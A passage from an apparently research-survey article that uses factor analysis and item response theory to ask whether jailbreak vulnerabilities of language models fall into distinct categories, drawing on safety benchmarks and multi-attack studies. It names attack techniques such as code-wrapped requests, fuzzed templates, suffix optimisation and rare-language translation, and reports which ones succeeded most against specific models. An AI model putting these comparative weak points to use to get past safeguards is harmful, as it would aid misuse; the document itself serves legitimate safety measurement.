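Most methods for choosing the number of factors start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the total variance lies along successive independent directions. With six attacks, the eigenvalues add up to six. When the correlations in the example are 0.64 and 0.32, the eigenvalues are 3.24, 1.32 and then 0.36 four times, so two directions stand out. When the correlations are 0.64 and 0.60, the eigenvalues are 4.08, 0.48 and then 0.36 four times, so only one direction stands out.

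Random data also produce some large eigenvalues by chance, and Horn's parallel analysis (1965) measures how large. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* describes a version in which researchers simulate 500 datasets of noise with as many models and variables as the real one. The 95th percentile of the largest simulated eigenvalue is the threshold for the first factor, the 95th percentile of the second largest is the threshold for the second, and so on. Researchers keep factors in order until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed its threshold. For pass/fail data, Stewart and colleagues ran a similar check using random tables in which each item had the same pass rate as in the real table. With 20 models and six attacks, noise alone often produces a second eigenvalue of 1.32 or more, so parallel analysis would probably miss the second factor, even though the two vulnerabilities correlate at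 only 0.5.

A different approach is to fit models with various numbers of factors and see how closely each reproduces the correlations. The two usual measures are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2-f,\,0)}{f\,(n-1)}}, \qquad \text{CFI}=1-\frac{\max(\chi^2-f,\,0)}{\max(\chi^2_0-f_0,\;\chi^2-f,\,0)}.$$

In these formulas, $n$ is the number of language models, and $\chi^2$ measures misfit and grows with $n$. The degrees of freedom, $f$, are the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the model uses to explain them. A two-factor model of the six attacks uses six loadings and one factor correlation to explain fifteen correlations, so $f = 15 - 7 = 8$. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no two attacks are correlated. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 or a CFI above 0.95 counts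 as a good fit.

Hardy and colleagues point out that these cutoffs come from simulations with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 items, so they may not suit other datasets. The measures can also miss small differences that matter to a taxonomy. When the true correlations are 0.64 and 0.60, a single factor with loadings of about 0.785 reproduces each of them to within 0.024.

Adding factors nearly always improves a model's fit to the data used to fit it, so a better test is to predict data held back from the fitting. Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses in their table, fitted each model to the rest, and scored its predictions for the hidden cells by log-loss. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the fitted model gave to what happened. A prediction of 90 percent has a loss of 0.11 if it comes true and 2.30 if it doesn't. Fonseca Rivera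 and colleagues instead hid all the responses of some language models, which is a harder test because the analysis starts with no information about those models.

Factor models that fit equally well can differ in how well they predict. On the leaderboard, the bifactor model and a model with one correlated factor per benchmark both had an RMSEA of 0.05. But given one item that a language model passed and one that it failed, the bifactor model gave the passed item the higher probability of being passed 95 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the correlated-factor model.

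The criteria also disagree about the number of factors. For the eight safety benchmarks, CFI supported three, one variant of parallel analysis supported three and another two, and no number of factors brought RMSEA below 0.06. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treated only the need for at least two as firmly established. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar disagreement for capability tests. One factor explained almost 70 percent of the variance, parallel analysis supported up to three, and the number that predicted best was sometimes two and sometimes more than three. When a study reports only one criterion, the researchers may have chosen the one that gave the clearest result.

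### Why 20 models are too few

All these methods depend on correlations estimated from a limited number of language models. The standard error of a correlation $r$ is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

With 20 models, the standard error is 0.15 for a correlation of 0.60 and 0.14 for one of 0.64. The 0.04 difference between the correlations is less than a third of either error. A true correlation of 0.60 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.3 to 0.9. A researcher would need roughly 950 models to bring the standard error down to 0.02, half the difference. Pass/fail scores would require even more models because they carry less information than success rates.

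Adding up the scores in each category helps, but 20 models are still too few to show whether role-play and encoding are nearly the same or exactly the same. When the correlations across categories are 0.60, the total of each model's three role-play scores correlates at 0.79 with the total of its three encoding scores. Correcting for the part of each total that is specific to single attacks gives back the factor correlation of 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.10. Categories that are less alike are somewhat easier to tell apart with 20 models. A factor correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.22, which is just small enough to make a correlation of 1 look unlikely.

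The formula also assumes that the language models are independent, but they rarely are. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Hardy and colleagues call this "pseudo-replication" and note that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and pulls the factors towards the largest families. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their 81 models, because models from the same developer share training methods. In an extreme case, a table of 20 models might contain four near-copies of each of five base models. It would then hold little more information than a table of five models, and the standard error for a correlation of 0.60 would be 0.32.

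Some published work on capabilities uses samples this small. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) derives a general factor from the 19 language models with complete data on five benchmarks, and some of the correlations it reports could come from as few as five models. Its main finding, that the benchmarks correlate positively, requires less precision than showing which benchmarks group together.

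Even much larger samples can give unstable results when there are thousands of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and fitted an IRT model to each. The 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38 percent of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors that discouraged extreme values raised the figure to 76 percent. An attack may therefore look like an especially good test of a weakness only because of which models were sampled.

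### Other causes of the same correlations

Even if the sample is large, the categories fit well and shuffled labels fit badly, each factor may not be a single weakness in the models. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether general intelligence, or $g$, is a single ability. This factor appears because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Language models show the same tendency. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 percent of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models.

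A general factor is weak evidence in any case, because one always appears when all the correlations are positive. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes van Bork and colleagues, who conclude that such data will support a general factor "whether or not a general factor underlies the data". Jailbreak success rates will probably correlate positively simply because some developers put more work into safety than others.

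In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how a general factor could arise from a large number of unrelated causes. His idea carries over easily to jailbreaks. Suppose each language model has a thousand small flaws, whose severities vary independently, and each attack depends on a random 64 percent of them. An attack's score is the total severity of the flaws it uses. Any two attacks share about 0.64 × 0.64 = 41 percent of the thousand flaws, so they correlate at about 0.41/0.64 = 0.64. More generally, if attacks $i$ and $j$ use fractions $q_i$ and $q_j$ of the flaws, then

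$$r_{ij} \approx \frac{q_i q_j}{\sqrt{q_i}\sqrt{q_j}} = \sqrt{q_i}\,\sqrt{q_j},$$

which is the pattern of a single factor with loadings $\sqrt{q_i}$ and $\sqrt{q_j}$. Here all the loadings are 0.8. A one-factor model would fit almost perfectly, although there are a thousand causes and none of them matters much. If attacks in the same category also share more flaws than attacks in different categories, category factors will appear as well.

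*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that this mechanism can approximate the correlations of any factor model as closely as one likes, so correlations alone can't distinguish the two. *Measuring mental capacity* likewise describes Thomson's model and the $g$ model as statistically indistinguishable but says they imply radically different views of how the brain works.

Critics of Thomson's theory have pointed out that, under the theory, tests that draw on more elements should load more highly on $g$, yet some very narrow mental tests also load highly. The theory can be tested similarly on jailbreaks, because if it holds, attacks that combine many techniques should generally have higher loadings than simple ones.

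van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed another mechanism, which they call mutualism. They suggest that mental abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other to grow, as a better memory helps a child to learn better strategies and better strategies make memory more efficient. In their model, ability $x_i$ grows according to

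$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ sets the speed of growth, $K_i$ is the level that the ability would reach by itself, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. When growth stops, the left side is zero, and the equation reduces to

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Each ability settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, drew all the limits $K_i$ independently, and set every $M_{ij}$ to 0.05. In this case, each $x_i$ is proportional to $K_i$ plus 0.2 times the sum of all sixteen limits. Because all the abilities share that sum, any two should correlate at 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. When the researchers set every $M_{ij}$ to zero, the correlations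 disappeared.

Mutualism can also produce categories. When van der Maas and colleagues divided the sixteen abilities into four groups, with $M_{ij}$ at 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups, a four-factor model fit the data, but models with one, two or three factors did not. The four factors were correlated, so a general factor appeared above them. Something similar could happen in safety training. If learning to refuse one role-play attack helps a model refuse other role-play attacks, and helps a little with encoding attacks, the success rates would look as though each category had its own underlying weakness.

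Using IRT instead of factor analysis does not remove the difficulty. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain that multidimensional IRT models are statistically equivalent to a type of network in which the items influence one another directly and there is no hidden factor. They write that a factor may be a cause, as temperature causes thermometer readings, or only a summary, like an economic index, which combines many things without causing any of them. If role-play vulnerability is only an index, it can still be used for prediction, but there is no single weakness to fix.

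### Telling the explanations apart

A realist, who takes factors to be real attributes, can accept that several mechanisms can produce the same correlations but argue that these mechanisms would have different effects under intervention. Suppose all role-play attacks exploit a single weakness, and a developer patches a model against one of them. If the patch blocks only that attack's wording, the others should work as well as before. If it reduces the shared weakness, all of them should become less effective, in proportion to their loadings.

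Thomson's account predicts that repairing the flaws one attack uses will partly protect a model against other attacks. In the example with a thousand flaws, repairing every flaw that one attack uses would also remove about 64 percent of the flaws that any other attack uses. Mutualism predicts that better resistance to one attack will spread to others gradually as training continues.

Observing change over time can help even without an experiment. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this and the $g$ theory does not, although both can fit a single round of test scores equally well. Researchers could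 save copies of a language model at intervals during safety training and check whether resistance to one attack predicts later gains in resistance to another.

But interventions on language models usually have side effects. Extra training against role-play may make a model refuse more often in general, which would lower the success rate of every attack whatever the cause of the correlations. An experimenter would need to check that the training doesn't change how the model responds to harmless requests or to attacks from other categories. Trying several patches would also help. If there is one weakness, every patch that reduces it should lower the success rates of the role-play attacks in the same proportions, whereas if there are many small flaws, the proportions should depend on which flaws each patch repairs.

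## What dimensions appear in models' answers to safety benchmarks?

The most direct evidence comes from factor analyses of safety benchmarks. Most benchmark items are harmful requests with no jailbreak, so the results are more relevant to categories of harm than to categories of jailbreak technique.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items in total. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. One of these, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), disguises the requests in unusual literary and scholarly styles. OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of *OR-Bench* (2024), contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, an error researchers call over-refusal. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains borderline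 health questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Fonseca Rivera's team fitted a separate one-dimensional IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight scores. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid mark for every item. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the scores, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent. They chose the three-factor solution and named the factors after the benchmarks that loaded on them.

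| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
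| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity measure | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

A benchmark's purpose predicted its factor poorly. The five benchmarks for refusing harmful requests loaded on three different factors. Two of these, refusal strictness and truthfulness, were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01), while refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65.

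OR-Bench-Hard loads on refusal strictness in the opposite direction from the other three benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard, so differences between models on this factor may largely reflect how readily they refuse requests of any kind.

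An average of such benchmarks is hard to interpret. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but when OR-Bench-Hard is included, the three pairwise correlations average −0.18. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 well-chosen items to reproduce the ranking of models by their average on all three benchmarks, and achieved a rank correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusal, the rank correlation rose to 0.96.

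Models that carry out fewer harmful instructions don't always refuse more harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports on 72 models that received both kinds of instructions for a care robot. The rate at which models carried out harmful instructions had almost no correlation (−0.10) with the rate at which they refused harmless ones. But 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10 percent of the harmless instructions, so refusal rates varied less than on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of especially difficult cases.

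### Is the third factor real?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they cannot cleanly decide between two and three factors. Eight benchmarks give only 28 correlations to explain. An exploratory model with two factors has 15 free parameters, and one with three has 21, so a close fit with three factors is not very surprising.

They also fitted IRT models directly to the individual items. For language models left out of the fitting, the average loss per response, calculated from their totals, was 0.416 with one dimension, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. Most of the improvement came from adding the second dimension. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions.

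Truthfulness and contextual harm each rest on just two benchmarks. Two benchmarks can form a factor for any reason that makes their scores agree, and one correlation isn't enough to show what the reason is. For contextual harm, an obvious alternative explanation is the scoring method, since AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the suite that use string matching, which searches a response for certain words.

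Models phrase their refusals differently. If the list of words included "I cannot" but not "that isn't something I'll help with", a model that tends to use the second phrase would score lower on both benchmarks, however safe its responses are, and the factor would partly measure wording.

The match between the factor and the scoring rule could be a coincidence. Eight benchmarks form 28 pairs, and two of those pairs became factors. If the pairing were random, the chance that one of the two would be the string-matching pair would be 1 in 14.

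The published correlations also give a rough idea of how much a shared scoring rule would have to explain. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, and their factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. If neither benchmark loads on any other factor, refusal strictness accounts for

$$0.65^2 \times 0.58 \approx 0.25$$

of their correlation. The remaining 0.33 must come from something else that the two benchmarks share. It could be a response to context, the scoring rule, or some of each.

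The name "contextual harm" doesn't fit AdvBench, which tests ordinary refusal, and it may not fit Health-ORSC either. Health-ORSC is meant to measure over-refusal and "safe completion", or giving useful general guidance on a borderline question without dangerous detail. A search for fixed words may detect a refusal, but it can't easily distinguish careful guidance from dangerous detail.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues keep the factor separate because AdvBench and Health-ORSC don't show the same trade-off with over-refusal as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This is some evidence of a real difference, although errors from string matching would also weaken the trade-off. They don't discuss the shared scoring rule, and their item-level analysis can't rule it out as an explanation because it uses the same judges' marks.

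A language model could re-score the existing responses to AdvBench and Health-ORSC as a direct test. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, string matching had probably separated them. For now, the evidence for contextual harm as a dimension of model behaviour is weak. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves describe their factor names as summaries of loading patterns and "not necessarily validated constructs".

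### Disguised requests

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark is the part of this suite closest to a test of jailbreak techniques. Galisai and colleagues took harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark and rewrote them as tasks such as interpreting a story or settling a theological debate, but kept the harmful goal. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84 percent of the time and the rewritten ones about 55 percent.

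This increase doesn't by itself show that disguised requests exploit a separate weakness, because the disguise could affect all models equally. In an IRT model, going from 3.84 to 55 percent means adding about 3.4 to the log-odds of a successful attack. If that happened to every model, one that failed on 1 percent of the plain requests would fail on 24 percent of the disguised ones, and one that failed on 10 percent would fail on 77 percent. The disguised requests would be much harder to refuse, but the models would stay in the same order and no new dimension would appear.

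In the factor analysis, the disguised requests loaded on the same factor as the plain requests of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refused plain requests more often also tended to resist the disguised ones. However, a single benchmark of disguised requests could not have formed its own factor, because anything peculiar to one benchmark goes into the leftover term $\varepsilon$.

The item-level models were less restricted, since the benchmark's 676 items could have formed a dimension of their own. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that these models recovered the same grouping of benchmarks, but the researchers tried no more than four dimensions. Giving each of the benchmark's five styles of disguise its own score would be a better test, because five scores are enough to form a factor if resistance to disguise varies separately from resistance to plain requests.

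### Request types and harm domains in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues studied the items within one benchmark, which let them test its categories directly. Their HarmBench data come from HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard where two language models grade every response. They counted a response as safe only if both judges gave it full marks. By this standard, the 81 models passed 67 percent of the 398 items on average.

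HarmBench has three types of request: 199 standard items, which ask directly for something harmful; 99 contextual items, which place the request in a longer scenario; and 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text. It also sorts the same items into seven harm domains: copyright, cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities, chemical and biological harm, harassment, and general harm.

The table compares statistical models of the responses by their held-out log-loss. Its last column converts each log-loss $\ell$ into $e^{-\ell}$, the typical probability that the fitted model assigned to the observed response.

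| Model of the responses | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scale, two-parameter IRT | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Single scale, best version | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory, no labels | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three request types | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven harm domains | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 figure makes the single scale look worse than it is. A simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination scored 0.330, so the two-parameter version probably did worse because there were too few language models to fit it well. The best single-scale version allows each item a minimum pass rate, but the model with three request types still beat it in all five random splits of the data, by 0.064 on average.

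Copyright was the most distinct of the three types. The factors for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while the copyright factor correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. If so, the clearest division between request types in HarmBench has little to do with how models recognise or refuse harmful requests.

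They therefore removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison. A single scale now had a log-loss of 0.293, and separate dimensions for standard and contextual requests reduced it to 0.278. The improvement appeared in all five divisions of the data, so the distinction between the two types does help with prediction. But it is small. The copyright-free set has about three-quarters of the items, so a gain of 0.015 there is worth about 0.011 over the whole benchmark. Most of the original gain of 0.064 probably came from separating copyright from everything else. (This is only a rough comparison, because the two analyses used different versions of the single scale.)

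### Why seven harm domains are not confirmed

The model with seven harm domains had the lowest log-loss, but this is weak support for the domains. Its log-loss was 0.003 lower than that of the model with three request types, while each model's log-loss varied by about 0.006 between divisions of the data. Both models also give the same 100 copyright items their own dimension, which is the most useful feature of each.

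The other six domains overlap heavily. Their factors mostly correlate at 0.65 to 0.85. When factors are this similar, a factor model can predict well even if it draws the boundaries between them in the wrong places.

Sorting the 298 other items into six piles at random would give each pile much the same mixture, so the six factors would correlate at nearly 1. The model would then predict about as well as one with two dimensions, one for copyright and one for everything else. Based on the figures above, that two-dimensional model would have a log-loss of about 0.27, close to the 0.255 for the real domains and much better than any single scale achieved. Someone who compared the random piles only with a single scale might therefore conclude that all seven categories were real.

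The real domains probably do a little better than random groupings would, so they may capture something, which could be the same thing the request types capture or something different. To find out which, a researcher could fit both sets of labels together and then shuffle the domain labels among the items, as Hardy and colleagues did with capability benchmarks. The reanalysis without copyright doesn't answer this question because it tested only the request types. Stewart and colleagues conclude only that one dimension is too few, and don't claim to have found the true number.

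### A result in favour of one dimension

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected ten responses to every prompt in every language of MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts from 18 harm categories in ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required to treat the data as one-dimensional. On another benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they describe as borderline.

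They also looked at the correlations that remained between prompts after fitting a single scale. If harm categories were separate dimensions, prompts from the same category should still have been clearly correlated. The average correlation was 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between categories, a difference that was unlikely to be due to chance but tiny.

Two features of the sample make this result less reliable. The 61 "models" were 16 base models run at up to four randomness settings, so many rows in the table were near-copies. The Grok models, which made up 16 of the 61, also had failure rates as high as 28 percent, while no configuration from another developer exceeded 12 percent. If one group of models does worse than the rest on most prompts, the first eigenvalue will be large whatever the reason for the gap.

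The results are also less contradictory than they seem. MultiJail has no copyright category, so it lacks the items that stood out most in HarmBench. And categories can differ somewhat even when the ratio of eigenvalues is high. If six harm domains all correlated at 0.75, which is typical of HarmBench, the first eigenvalue would be 4.75 and the others 0.25. The ratio would be 19, even though any two domains would share only 56 percent of their variance.

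The evidence supports a clear separation between copyright and the other harm categories, and a strong overlap among the others. A model that readily helps with cybercrime will usually also be worse than average on harassment and misinformation. The categories may still differ enough to justify testing them separately, but neither HarmBench nor MultiJail provides good evidence that each one reflects a separate weakness.

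### Why a single scale can still predict totals

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) set out to rank models using fewer items. They assumed a single safety ability for each of six benchmarks and found that this worked well for that purpose. The estimated abilities ranked models almost exactly as their total scores did, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. Their HarmBench data also came from HELM Safety, so data from the same leaderboard support both a successful single ranking and Stewart and colleagues' case against a single dimension.

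The two findings are compatible because of how a one-dimensional IRT model estimates ability. Let $x_j$ be 1 if a language model responds safely to item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the version that Spagliardi and colleagues used, the estimate $\hat\theta$ is the value that satisfies

$$\hat\theta + \sum_j a_j P_j(\hat\theta) = \sum_j a_j x_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the item's discrimination and $P_j(\hat\theta)$ is the predicted probability of a safe response. The left side increases with $\hat\theta$, so the estimate depends on the responses only through the weighted total on the right. With many items and positive weights, the weighted total usually ranks models in nearly the same order as the plain total. This is true however many dimensions influence the responses.

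Two models can have the same total score but different weaknesses. Suppose one model responds safely to 90 of 100 harassment items and 50 of 100 cybercrime items, and another does the reverse. Both have a total of 140, and if all items have the same discrimination and difficulty, both get the same estimated ability. The single scale then predicts that each model will respond safely about 70 percent of the time in each domain. Its predicted totals are almost exactly right, but its prediction for each domain is off by about 20 percentage points.

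Log-loss reveals the error because it is calculated from the prediction for each response. In the example, predicting 70 percent everywhere gives a log-loss of 0.61, while predicting the correct 90 or 50 percent for each domain gives 0.51. Stewart and colleagues measured this kind of error, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues mainly checked rankings by total score.

Short tests can reproduce such rankings for a similar reason. On HarmBench, 17 items chosen to suit each model gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and 17 random items gave 0.92. A random sample tends to contain roughly the same mixture of harms as the full benchmark, so it can preserve the ranking without isolating any one attribute. That may be enough for someone who needs only an overall ranking, but it would not help a developer decide whether to work on cybercrime or harassment.

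### What remains untested about techniques

Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model could resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection. The analyses of harm categories could easily miss such a difference, because their items differ mainly in what they ask for. Even HarmBench's contextual items, which change the form of the request, are not sorted by technique, such as role-play or persuasion.

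The language results hint that models may differ more in which attack techniques work on them than in which kinds of harm they allow. Attackers sometimes translate a harmful request into a language that is rare in training data, hoping that safety training covered it less well. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok ones, were most vulnerable in English. Across the Grok configurations, prompts succeeded 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali.

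Changing the form of the prompt through translation made some models more vulnerable and others less vulnerable, even though harm categories hardly mattered in the same data. A general increase in difficulty can't explain this pattern, so the researchers had to give each model a separate adjustment for each language. When they checked the Grok responses in English and three less common languages, only 2.2 percent showed that the model had failed to understand the prompt, so misunderstanding was not the main reason for the differences.

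These results cover only translation, so they don't show whether models vulnerable to it are also vulnerable to other unusual forms of text, such as ciphers. To test technique categories, researchers need to apply several attacks from each category to the same harmful requests and models, so that differences between requests don't affect the comparison.

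## Do models that fail against one kind of jailbreak fail against the others?

Several teams have tried many attacks on the same set of models. The resulting table can give two different correlations, which people often confuse.

Comparing the columns for two attacks shows whether the same models are vulnerable to both, while comparing the rows for two models shows whether the same attacks work on both, which security researchers call transfer. The invented success rates below show how much the results of these two comparisons can differ.

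| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 55% | 25% |
| B | 85% | 45% | 15% |
| C | 75% | 55% | 15% |
| D | 75% | 45% | 25% |

Attack 1 works best on every model and attack 3 worst, so the success rates for any two models have a correlation of 0.95 or more across attacks. But the success rates for any two attacks have a correlation of exactly 0 across models. Models A and B are more vulnerable than C and D to attack 1, for example, but this doesn't help predict which models are more vulnerable to attack 2.

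A jailbreak category is supposed to group attacks that defeat the same models, so only the correlations between attacks' success rates across models test the categories directly. High transfer may mean only that some attacks work better than others on every model. Average success rates don't test the categories directly either, since two attacks can exploit the same weakness even if one works three times as often.

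### Eleven models and twenty attacks

Hong and colleagues followed up their taxonomies with a large controlled experiment on six hosted models, which they could only query, and five smaller open models, which they ran themselves. Sixteen of the 20 attacks need only a model's replies, so the team ran them on all 11 models. The other four, including GCG, use a model's internal signals, so the team ran them only on the open models.

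Every attack started from the same 100 harmful requests. To choose them, the team gave 300 requests to 29 models without any jailbreak, then kept the 50 that most often got harmful answers and the 50 that least often did. Three judges scored the responses: a language model given only the response, a classifier also given a description of the harmful behaviour, and a rule that searched for refusal phrases. The main results use the language model's scores, partly because the classifier's verdicts on one attack changed drastically with the description it was given.

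GPT-5.2 had the lowest average attack success rate, 4.7 percent across the sixteen attacks. But GPTFuzzer, which uses another language model to rewrite known jailbreak templates until one works, succeeded 41.8 percent of the time, so the other fifteen attacks averaged only about 2 percent.

Hong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 has a weakness to adaptive search. If so, two other attacks that use a model's replies to improve their prompts, PAIR and TAP, should also have done well. The success rates of the fifteen other attacks add up to only about 33 percentage points, so PAIR and TAP can't have averaged more than 17 percent. Repeated tries may explain part of GPTFuzzer's result. It could make up to ten queries per request, and ten independent tries that each succeed 5.3 percent of the time would give 41.8 percent. (TAP had many tries as well, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.)

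Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash had similar average attack success rates, 11.0 and 9.2 percent, but different weak points. CodeChameleon, which hides a request inside a programming task, succeeded against Claude 68 percent of the time, while no attack succeeded more than 36 percent of the time against Gemini. But Gemini's average on the other fifteen attacks was at least slightly higher than Claude's. If vulnerability had a single dimension, Claude should have been at least as vulnerable as Gemini to those attacks too.

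This hints at more than one dimension, although the difference on the other attacks may be noise. It doesn't show that CodeChameleon's category is one of those dimensions, because Claude may have a flaw that only CodeChameleon exploits.

### Categories that change places

Hong and colleagues also grouped the attacks by technique and compared how well the groups did against defended models. On the hosted models, prompt transformation, which includes encoding, beat the next best group by 2.3 percentage points. Without CodeChameleon, that group fell 1.7 points behind. On the local models, attacks that use a language model to search for or refine prompts led by 3.9 points, but fell 2.0 points behind without GPTFuzzer.

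These reversals are unsurprising, since attacks in the same group differ so much. Without any defence, the five prompt transformation attacks had average success rates on the hosted models ranging from 9.0 percent for one that translates the request to 56.3 percent for CodeChameleon. Hong and colleagues conclude that their categories do not support a stable overall ranking. This doesn't rule out shared weaknesses, but a figure such as "encoding attacks succeed 14 percent of the time" may mostly reflect which encoding attacks the evaluator included.

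Even for a single named attack, results can depend on how the attack is implemented as well as on its technique. ABJAttack has a helper language model write part of its prompt, and changing the helper raised its success rate on Qwen3-8B from 27 to 61 percent. Two helpers had nearly equal success rates, 44 and 42 percent, but only 18 of the 100 requests succeeded with both.

### When an attack makes a model safer

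One difference between the categories remained after these checks. Their attacks backfired at different rates, meaning that a model gave a harmful answer to the plain request but a safe one once the attack had rewritten it. On the local models, this happened on 24.1 percent of requests for transformation attacks, 21.4 percent for attacks that split up a request or conceal its intent, and 16.1 percent for assisted search. The pattern held when the team left out any one of 15 attacks, and under two of the judges.

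The shared trait may have little to do with safety. Hong and colleagues argue that the models often failed to carry out the rewritten task. Ministral-8B, for example, produced a plan for a charity fraud when asked directly, but returned an empty response when it first had to reconstruct the request from code. Qwen3-8B identified a word drawn in text characters but did not go on to the harmful task, and a judge marks both responses as safe.

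Across the sixteen shared attacks, such reversals occurred on 20.3 percent of requests for the local models and 4.2 percent for the hosted ones. This gap is somewhat misleading, because an attack can remove a harmful answer only if the model would have given one. The local models gave harmful answers to 36.0 percent of the plain requests and the hosted models to 10.3 percent. The attacks removed about 56 percent of those answers on the local models and 41 percent on the hosted ones. The local models' higher rate of harmful answers to plain requests accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap in reversals, and the rest could be because the local models are worse at following the rewritten prompts.

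The same adjustment changes another of the paper's comparisons. Attacks produced harmful answers on about 23 percent of the requests that the hosted models had handled safely, and on about 33 percent of those that the local models had handled safely. As shares of all requests, the figures are closer, at 20.4 percent and 21.2 percent, because the hosted models had handled more requests safely before the attacks.

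A model's failure to understand the prompt can't explain every reversal either. GCG only adds a string of characters and leaves the request readable, but it had the highest reversal rate on the local models, 31.7 percent. An attack that uses persuasion in ordinary language reached 27.8 percent. Perhaps the extra text made the prompts look suspicious, or rewriting the request removed some of its harmful content.

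Still, even occasional failures to understand could create a false dimension. A success rate can be written as

$$s = e\,w,$$

where $e$ is the probability that the model can carry out the rewritten task and $w$ is the probability that it then gives a harmful answer. Suppose three models all have $w = 0.8$ for two ciphers, but their values of $e$ are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both ciphers will succeed 8, 40 and 72 percent of the time. The two columns correlate perfectly, and an analyst might report a dimension called "resistance to encoding". In fact the models are equally willing to help, and the first merely reads ciphers badly. A tester could estimate $e$ separately by putting harmless requests into the same ciphers.

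### Why attacks transfer between models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) conducted the most extensive of these studies of transfer, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each from 20 open models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A language-model judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

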